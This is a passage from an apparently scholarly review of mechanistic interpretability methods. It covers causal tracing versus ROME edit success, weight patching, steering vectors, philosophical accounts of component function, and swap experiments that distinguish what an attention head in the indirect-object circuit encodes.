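The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one separately at nine layers. Edit success was the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The tracing effect was the share of the original answer's probability that came back when they restored five adjacent MLP layers. They then used regression to predict edit success from the layer, the tracing effect or both. R² is the share of the variation in edit success that each regression explains.

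| Predictors | R² for ROME |
|---|---|
| tracing effect | 0.016 |
| layer | 0.947 |
| layer and tracing effect | 0.948 |

Once the layer was known, the tracing effect added almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Many facts traced to layers 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 worked almost perfectly.

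ROME is a poor test case because its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried methods and editing tasks where success varied more. Across these, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing effects still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset. They were also similar when facts were located by zeroing activations instead of adding noise, so the problems with noise described earlier are unlikely to explain them.

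### Storing, retrieving and overriding a fact

Hase and colleagues suspected that the mismatch arose because tracing and editing are different tasks. Tracing restores a true fact to a damaged prompt, while editing inserts a false one into an intact prompt. They therefore designed four variants that resemble tracing more closely. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the tasks were:

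| Task | Subject | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| standard edit | intact | raise "Sweden" |
| tracing reversal | intact | raise the answer that the noisy prompt gives |
| fact erasure | intact | lower "Spain" |
| fact amplification | intact | raise "Spain" |
| fact forcing | noisy | raise "Spain" |

Tracing was most informative for fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. It was less informative for erasure, even though deleting a fact seems to require finding it. Fine-tuning the weights of one or more layers on fact forcing produced the gain of about 3 points, which was statistically reliable but too small to be useful. Always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

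One explanation is that a model can store a fact in one place and retrieve it into the residual stream in another, while an edit in a third place supplies a conflicting answer. Tracing finds activations that carry the information, and these may be far from the weights that supplied it. An edit only has to write a strong enough signal somewhere before the model produces its answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME may override information that other layers have gathered, and summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

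This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact. But if the conjecture is right, a successful edit at one layer can't show that the original fact was stored there.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of overriding inside an edited model. It edited GPT-2 XL to give Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace and converted the residual stream at each layer into vocabulary tokens. Before the edit, "South" (from "South Africa") became the top token at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The edited fact seems to reach the output by a shorter route, probably because ROME chooses v* for its effect on the final answer. This is a single example, and reading tokens from intermediate layers can miss information stored in another form.

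*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) provides more systematic evidence, but it is harder to interpret. It used a dictionary of features trained to imitate the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B. After an edit, a score for how well these features account for the model's answer fell by a median of about 0.3 on the edited prompts and hardly changed for neighbouring facts. The edit changes the MLP outputs that the dictionary was trained to imitate, so a worse fit on the edited fact is almost inevitable, whether or not the model now computes that fact in a new way.

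### Does a trace identify one layer?

A trace can also change when the fact doesn't. Benz and colleagues traced three prompts about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Layer with the largest effect |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Likewise, two wordings of a fact about the Space Needle traced to different layers, 18 and 14. The results tended to fall in the same region of the model, so they are stronger evidence against locating a fact in a single layer than against the general claim about middle layers. ROME's single-layer edits carry over to most paraphrases. That would be surprising if the model retrieved the fact from a different layer for each wording, unless the edits override whatever the other layers retrieve.

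Larger differences appear when the same knowledge takes different forms. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A rule's formula and verbal description had their largest effects in earlier layers than specific instances of the rule did. Further training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026) found that the peak for Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, but it still uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit.

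Trying edits directly gives better results. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer and compared three ways of choosing a layer. The table shows the average success of edits on WikiBio, the dataset where the single fixed layer did worst.

| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
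| best single layer for all facts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| layer chosen by tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The first two rows have an advantage because the researchers chose those layers using results on the test facts. But layers chosen on separate facts generally performed well too. Since one layer suits most facts, success may depend more on how easily later layers can use a change made there than on where the model stored each fact.

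Tracing is a more reliable guide to token position than to layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two ordinary language models with two diffusion models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In all four, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by measuring edit success.

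### Separating the source of a signal from its route

Activation patching can't distinguish a component that creates a signal from one that passes it on. *Weight patching*, introduced by Sun and colleagues, can separate the two when researchers have two versions of a model and only one shows the behaviour. Suppose component A of an instruction-tuned model detects the instruction to write in capitals, and component B copies A's signal to a later position. In the base model, A doesn't detect the instruction, but B has the same weights. The researcher gives both models the same prompt and copies one item at a time from the tuned model into the base model.

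| Copied from the tuned model | Does the signal reach the later position? |
|---|---|
| A's activation | yes |
| A's weights | yes |
| B's activation | yes |
| B's weights | no |

Copying B's activation brings the signal with it, whereas copying B's weights gives the base model nothing new to pass on.

For the instruction to write in capitals in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly selected MLP neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the top early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons supply the signal and the middle heads gather and route it.

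The method may underestimate attention heads as sources. For each head, the researchers copied the query and output weights but not the key and value weights, which several heads can share. If training stored part of the signal in the key and value weights, the test would miss it. The method also finds only the sources of differences between the two models. To locate the source of a fact that both learned in pretraining, researchers would need a pair in which only one model had learned it.

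### When steering works almost anywhere

As with editing, a large steering effect doesn't show that the layer being steered stores the relevant information. A researcher could make a model answer "Rome" to almost any prompt by adding a large enough vector in the direction of "Rome" to the final residual stream, but this wouldn't show that the final layer stores the location of the Colosseum.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a less obvious case in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model. Earlier work had used probes to find 16 of its 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and had steered the model by shifting those heads' activations by the average difference between truthful and false answers. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than doing the same at 16 random heads, which looked like good evidence that the selected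 heads were special.

They then used pairs of truthful and false answers to train the best possible intervention for each set of heads. With these interventions, the random heads were often as effective as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as fine-tuning that was not restricted to particular heads. Intervening on just one head matched the fine-tuned model for five of 24 heads chosen at random, and none of the five had stood out in probing.

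The result shows that a powerful intervention can succeed at locations with no special connection to the behaviour. It doesn't show that truthfulness is spread over the whole network, because much of what these interventions added may have come from their training data, and the heads may only have passed it on. The simpler method had distinguished between the heads, but partly because the directions it added were noisy at heads with poor probe accuracy.

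### What lets a direction change behaviour

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a direction that represents a concept may still have little effect on the output. Let v be a small change to an activation, and let J be the matrix that converts it into changes in the logits. Let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. To first order, the change in the concept's total probability is

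σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The factors are:

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv): how strongly the change affects the output at all.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r): how easily the concept's probability can move in this context.
- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv): whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

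If the concept's tokens have total probability q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% and about 0.1 when q is 1%. With the other factors equal, the same direction has about a fifth of the effect when q is 1% as when it is 50%, even though the model represents the concept in the same way.

Across 50 concepts in four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, adding a concept's direction could make the concept less likely. The best direction for a concept also differed greatly between contexts. A weak steering effect on one set of prompts is therefore poor evidence that a direction is irrelevant in general.

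Shafran and Geva also restricted probes to directions with high capacity. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had evidently relied partly on directions that help with detection but hardly affect the output.

### Testing whether the model uses the direction

Like patching, successful steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour but not that the model normally uses it, because the added vector may be unnaturally large or act through a hidden pathway. To test whether the model normally uses the direction, researchers need to start with the values it takes on ordinary prompts.

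For truthfulness, researchers could pair questions that the unsteered model answers truthfully with similar ones that it answers falsely. If the model uses the direction, activation values along it should differ between the two groups. Replacing only that value in a truthful run with the value from its paired run should then make a false answer more likely, and the reverse swap should make a truthful answer more likely. The same swaps at random heads would be a control. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, a trained vector could succeed at random heads, but swapping in a natural value can only have an effect if the head already carries relevant information. A null result would be less conclusive, because other components might compensate.

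Researchers could also compare the circuits behind steered and unsteered behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that steering vectors with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 worked through largely interchangeable circuits when added at the same layer, so different vectors can evidently act through the same later components. These circuits were found by comparing steered with unsteered runs, so they show how the vectors act, but not how the model produces the behaviour without them. To learn whether steering uses the model's normal circuit, researchers could find a second circuit from pairs of unsteered prompts and check whether each circuit can reproduce the other's effect.

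## When does a causal effect establish what a component does?

Steering and patching can both change a model's behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Changing the output is therefore not enough to show what a component does, and researchers disagree about what else they need. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some comes from the word "function", which philosophers of biology use in at least three senses.

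### Three senses of "function"

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (Craver, 2001) applies this definition to the heart, which functions as a pump if it can pump blood and its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system delivers oxygen to the body. A part therefore has a function only relative to a capacity that somebody wants to explain. Relative to GPT-2 small's ability to pick the indirect object, the function of head 9.9 is to copy the name "Mary". Negative name mover 10.7 works against that ability, but it could have a function relative to something else the model does, such as keeping its predictions from becoming too confident.

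Craver argues that this definition includes too little about how parts work together. Swapping two spoonfuls of gin in a glass doesn't change the volume. A heart and a kidney can't be swapped in this way, because each does a different job at a particular place and time. To describe a part's role in a mechanism, a researcher has to say what it acts on, where it is and when it acts. The description of an S-inhibition head would include that it acts at the last token, before the name movers, and changes their queries.

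In the third sense, called *etiological*, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windshield wipers, which are there because they remove water. In a language model, a component's function in this sense is the effect that training shaped it to produce. Head 9.9 may copy names because copying lowered the loss on text that looked nothing like an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence.

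| Sense of "function" | Claim about head 9.9 | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| contribution to a capacity | copying a name helps the model to pick the indirect object | changing the head changes the answer as copying predicts |
| place in a mechanism | the head copies at the last token, after the S-inhibition heads have steered its attention | interventions on single connections |
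| product of training | training shaped the head because copying lowered the loss | comparisons between stages of training, or between models trained on different text |

Millikan (2021), who developed the idea of "proper functions", considers it pointless to argue over which analysis of function is correct, and instead asks how clear and useful each notion is. Researchers who report a component's function should still say which claim their experiment supports. For example, ablating a component of a trained model gives no direct evidence of why training produced that component.

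### Causes as difference-makers

Interventions are the natural evidence for the first two senses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the general method as altering a proposed mechanism part by part to learn what each part contributes. The method fits the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. By this standard, if ablating a component changes the answer, that component is a cause of the answer on the tested prompts. The ablation doesn't show which operation the component performs, since ablating either a head that copies "Mary" or a head that suppresses "John" would affect the answer.

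Researchers can learn more about a component by setting it to several values and recording the effect of each than by only removing it. Removing either a radio's tuning circuit or its battery silences it, but only turning the dial changes the station. Geiger and colleagues gather this kind of evidence with interchange interventions. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if swapping activations has the effects that the algorithm predicts. If a part of the network and a variable in the algorithm responded alike to every possible intervention, it would be hard to say what else would be required for the part to have the variable's role.

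In practice, researchers test a limited set of interventions, and a flexible enough alignment map can make almost any algorithm pass these tests. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers need a hypothesis before they can search for an alignment, and that a low score doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is wrong.

Two algorithms that pass the same tests can also be compatible descriptions at different levels. Biologists explain a neuron's firing as a single event in a brain circuit, or as the opening and closing of channels in a cell membrane. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks likewise have no single correct decomposition, and that the best description depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. This pluralism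 doesn't help when two descriptions of the same head make incompatible predictions.

### Three rungs of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more cautious about what interventions show. They use Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, which sorts questions by the evidence needed to answer them. Their example is refusal, including cases where a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, makes the model comply with a harmful request.

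| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do the activations at a layer predict refusal? | a probe can decode refusal from the layer | whether the layer computes refusal |
| 2. Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions | whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
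| 3. Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused refusal? | that change would have caused refusal in that run | whether the same holds for other prompts |

Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the second rung, where it supports claims about average effects over a set of prompts. If S is the set of patched components, x a prompt, y the output and h̃ the replacement value, a typical result is

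average over x of P(y | S set to h̃, x) ≠ average over x of P(y | x)

Researchers often report such a result as having found "the mechanism", which adds the claims that the behaviour needs S and that no other set of components would be sufficient.

Joshi and colleagues also ask which explanations researchers can distinguish with the evidence they have. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, a set of experiments on a model supports a class of explanations, and researchers need a new kind of experiment to distinguish between them. Testing more prompts doesn't help if the rival explanations predict the same result for every prompt.

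A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that about half used wording that could suggest more than the method had shown, such as saying that a component "encodes" something on the basis of a patching result. This finding depends on how the study assigned verbs to rungs, and the paper acknowledges that some of the wording may be convention.

They are probably too pessimistic about the third rung, where they consider most claims unverifiable without additional controlled data. Mueller points out that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in a neural network because researchers have full control over its computation. A researcher who wants to know whether the model would have refused a prompt with a particular head set to zero can set that head to zero and run the prompt again. The difficult part is deciding which replacement to use and what else to hold fixed, or connecting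 the activation with a human concept such as honesty. Uniqueness is harder to establish on any rung, because testing one set of components doesn't rule out the others.

### When is a useful intervention enough?

Some researchers doubt that they need such claims at all. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for *pragmatic interpretability*, which Joshi and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own view. In this approach, researchers choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods by results on those tasks instead of by internal measures. Nanda and colleagues favor this because internal measures, such as how accurately a method reconstructs activations, have in practice been poor evidence that the method found the structure a model had learned.

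Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative only if it carries over to other conditions, and that it often doesn't. Probes fail on new kinds of data, and edits revert when someone rewords the prompt. A correct account of the mechanism could help predict such failures, which is a good reason to want one before using a method in untested conditions. The objection is weaker against a tool that a team keeps retesting on fresh data, such as a probe that flags harmful requests, because the claim that the tool works under those conditions doesn't depend on knowing what any component does.

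### From relevance to role, and from role to organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most interventions establish that a component is relevant but not what it does. The paper draws on neuroscience, where the same problem arose decades earlier.

When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song breaks down at once, which suggests that singing requires the region. But when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers after a while. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so the immediate effect reflects more than the region's own contribution.

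Ablating a head can disturb later layers in a similar way, and self-repair can hide part of the head's contribution. But a language model's weights don't change during an ablation, so any compensation has to happen within the same run. The closest equivalent to the finch's recovery would be to ablate a head, train the model further and see whether the behaviour returns.

We can know each part's role without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a region of the mouse motor cortex. While a mouse waits to respond, neurons on both sides of the brain show activity that predicts the coming movement. Each side might maintain this activity by itself, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other.

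Two interventions helped distinguish these possibilities. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but returned to the expected pattern soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. The results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and that an intact side can restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from.

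Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs, then use it to predict where and when an effect should appear, what should change downstream and what should stay the same. They do not test in the paper whether this procedure leads to better explanations, but each step makes a hypothesis easier to refute.

### Causes that single interventions miss

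Derived predictions can still mislead if a test overlooks some of the causes. Mueller identifies two ways this happens. The first is *overdetermination*, where several causes are each sufficient, as in the OR circuit. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it, removing one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it.

In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Backup heads are an example, and researchers can find them by first ablating the components they already know about. Overdetermination is harder to detect because no single ablation shows researchers where to look. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of similar components usually add up enough for researchers to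 detect each one.

Components with similar effects can also have different roles. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both make a country's name more likely. Their effects could be nearly identical on a narrow set of questions about countries. Telling them apart would require questions about rivers or elections.

The second problem is that effects don't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. Yet the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have lived if it had never moved. A network can have the same structure:

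b = a, d = a, y = b − d

Raising a by 1 raises b by 1, and raising b alone by 1 raises y by 1. But raising a leaves y at zero, because the effects of b and d on y cancel out. A researcher who keeps only components that affect the output would discard a and would not learn what determines b.

Mueller shows how much the choice of which effect to measure can matter, using Pythia-70M, which continues a list numbered 1, 2, 3 with a 4. An earlier circuit for this behaviour included a *feature*, here a learned direction in the output of an attention layer, that seemed to represent succession. The feature had no inputs in the circuit because the search had measured effects on the final answer. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature's own activation instead, and found inputs in three layers. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the second sequences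 of numbers in any order, and those in the third increasing sequences. These inputs supported the label "succession" but also narrowed it, since the feature responded mainly to numbers.

This fits the recommendation from Sharkey and colleagues that a description of a component's role cover both what activates it and what its activation causes. They also warn that a biased dataset can make an incorrect label look convincing. Mueller labelled the features by hand, partly from the inputs that activated them, so the labels could have this problem.

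Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active, to find more of the relevant causes. Researchers should also keep some components that affect only other parts of the circuit. Keeping all of them would make the circuit too large to understand, so Mueller suggests using varied data to filter out the ones that matter for only a few inputs.

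### Does a role settle what a state represents?

An activation usually carries information about many things at once, and its causal role can help to determine which of them the model represents. In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
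2. The system can use that information.
3. Using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The fourth condition excludes a lot of incidental information. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver choosing a route uses only the information about the streets, so in that use the map represents only the streets.

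Yetman applies the same reasoning to a state that carries information about parts of speech. If the model uses the state for grammar, ablating it should make nouns and verbs harder to identify. If the ablation only makes it harder to distinguish dogs from horses, the state doesn't play the proposed role in grammar. Yetman also cites a control suggested by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in which probes for other properties should give roughly the same predictions after an intervention on one property. The control shows that the other information is still present, but researchers need behavioural tests to find out whether the model can still use it.

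Yetman doesn't offer a general theory of what determines a representation's content, and knowing a representation's role isn't always enough to choose between two candidate contents. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", John is both the repeated name and the giver. A state that helps the model avoid "John" could represent either fact. If the second clause began with "Alice gave", there would still be a giver but no repeated name, so the two interpretations would predict different activations.

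### Assigning roles from two effects

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tried to identify the roles of attention heads that help GPT-2 Large answer questions in two steps. For example, to name the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, a model first has to identify Portugal, the intermediate answer that they call the *bridge*. The corrupted prompt replaces Santos with Lionel Messi, which changes both the bridge and the final answer.

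They restored each head's clean output in a corrupted run and measured the share of the logit difference that this recovered, once for the bridge and once for the final answer. They averaged each effect over 100 cases and assigned a role only to heads with at least one effect of 0.01 or more. If one effect was more than twice the other, they assigned the head to that step, and otherwise to both. Of the 720 heads, 54 met the threshold, of which 14 were "bridge-dominant", 9 were "final-dominant" and 31 contributed to both steps. The median layer was 23 for bridge-dominant heads and 31 for final-dominant heads (p = 0.016), which fits the idea that the model finds the country before the leader.

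The measurements do not fully support the labels. Zhao and colleagues measured the bridge effect with a separate prompt that asked only for the bridge, such as the person's country. A large effect shows that the head helps the model answer this simpler question, but not that it supplies the country when the model works out the head of state. The threshold is also low, since a head that restores 1.2% of one difference and 0.5% of the other counts as bridge-dominant. The difference in depth could also arise because the model needs fewer layers for a one-step question.

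Zhao and colleagues describe the labels as "causal functional biases" rather than as a division of the network into separate modules. That is the better description, because more than half of the heads contribute to both steps.

A swap between two-step questions would test the stronger claim. For example, the base prompt could ask for the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, and the source prompt could ask for the official language of the country that contains the Colosseum. If a head carries the bridge, which here is the country, copying its output from the source should move the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome". If it carries the final answer, the swap should move the answer towards "Italian". The answer would also move towards "Rome" if the head carries the landmark's identity. To check for this, researchers could ask when the Eiffel Tower was built and see whether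 the same swap moves the answer towards the Colosseum's date.

### Two accounts of one head

The same approach can distinguish two accounts of a head that make identical predictions about ablation. Consider a hypothetical head that, like the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, steers the name movers away from the repeated name. It might do so in either of two ways:

- **Identity:** it sends the message "avoid John".
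- **Position:** it sends the message "avoid the first name in the sentence".

On the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", both messages lead to "Mary". Suppose the head adds 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and nothing else in the model favours either name. Replacing the head's output with its average over sentences in which each name is repeated equally often in each position removes the message and reduces the logit difference from 3 to 0, as both accounts predict.

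They make different predictions about swaps. The table shows the logit difference for the original sentence after a researcher replaces the head's output with its output from another sentence. The last column describes a head that sends both messages, with identity contributing 1 and position contributing 2.

| Source of the head's output | Repeated name | Its position | Identity | Position | Both |
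|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave" | John | first | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave" | John | second | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| "When Mary and John went to the office, Mary gave" | Mary | first | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave" | Mary | second | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| average over all four cases | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

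The second and third rows separate the accounts because each changes only the name or only its position. The fourth row is a common matched prompt for this task, in which only the second "John" becomes "Mary". This changes both the name and its position, so it produces a large effect without distinguishing the accounts. Patching every head in the model with this prompt would still not show which message any of them sends.

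The swaps also measure how much each message contributes. If the contributions add, identity accounts for half the sum of the first two rows, which is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for the head in the last column. Position accounts for half the sum of the first and third rows, or (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The fourth row should then equal −1 − 2 = −3. A different value would mean that the two messages interact or that the head also sends something else.

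### Evidence that strengthens a claim about role

The swaps are convincing because they test specific predictions on which the accounts disagree. Researchers can also test predictions about how the head affects the answer. If it works by directing the name movers' attention, a successful swap should move that attention from "Mary" to "John", and holding the name movers' queries at their original values should remove the effect. If the answer still changed with the queries held, the head would have to act by some other route, even though the first test had succeeded.

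*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) has AI agents observe a component, propose a precise hypothesis and test it before choosing a role from a fixed list. This order prevents an agent from assigning a role based on a pattern alone. But if the test is an ablation and several roles on the list would produce the same drop, passing it gives no reason to prefer one of them. The agent would do better to name a rival role before testing and look for a prompt where the two roles would produce different results.

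Checking what should stay the same is as important as checking the predicted change. Swapping the head's message should change the relative probabilities of "Mary" and "John" but not the total probability of names. If names also become less likely overall, the head may do more than hypothesized, or the intervention may have disrupted later layers. Swapping in the same message from another sentence, as in the first row of the table, should change nothing.

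*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) takes another test from neuroscience, which checks whether damage to a component impairs one function and leaves others intact. If ablating the head ruins IOI but not subject–verb agreement, the head may be specific to IOI, or IOI may be the more fragile task. A second head whose ablation ruins agreement but not IOI would count against the second explanation, because a single difference in fragility could not produce both results. This pattern, called a *double dissociation*, shows that the tasks depend on different components, but researchers still need the swaps to find out what each component does.

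Finally, a correct account should transfer to new inputs. Mueller recommends evaluation data that differ from the original data in controlled ways, since a random sample of similar sentences would repeat the same coincidences. In the table, the first name is always the second word of the sentence, so "avoid the first name" and "avoid the second word" give the same predictions. Adding a phrase at the start, as in "Last week, when John and Mary went to the office", makes the predictions differ. If a message copied from an original sentence still steers the model away from "John", the head encodes the order of the names. If it doesn't, the head may encode a fixed position in the text, and "avoid the first name" was correct only for the sentences in the original test.
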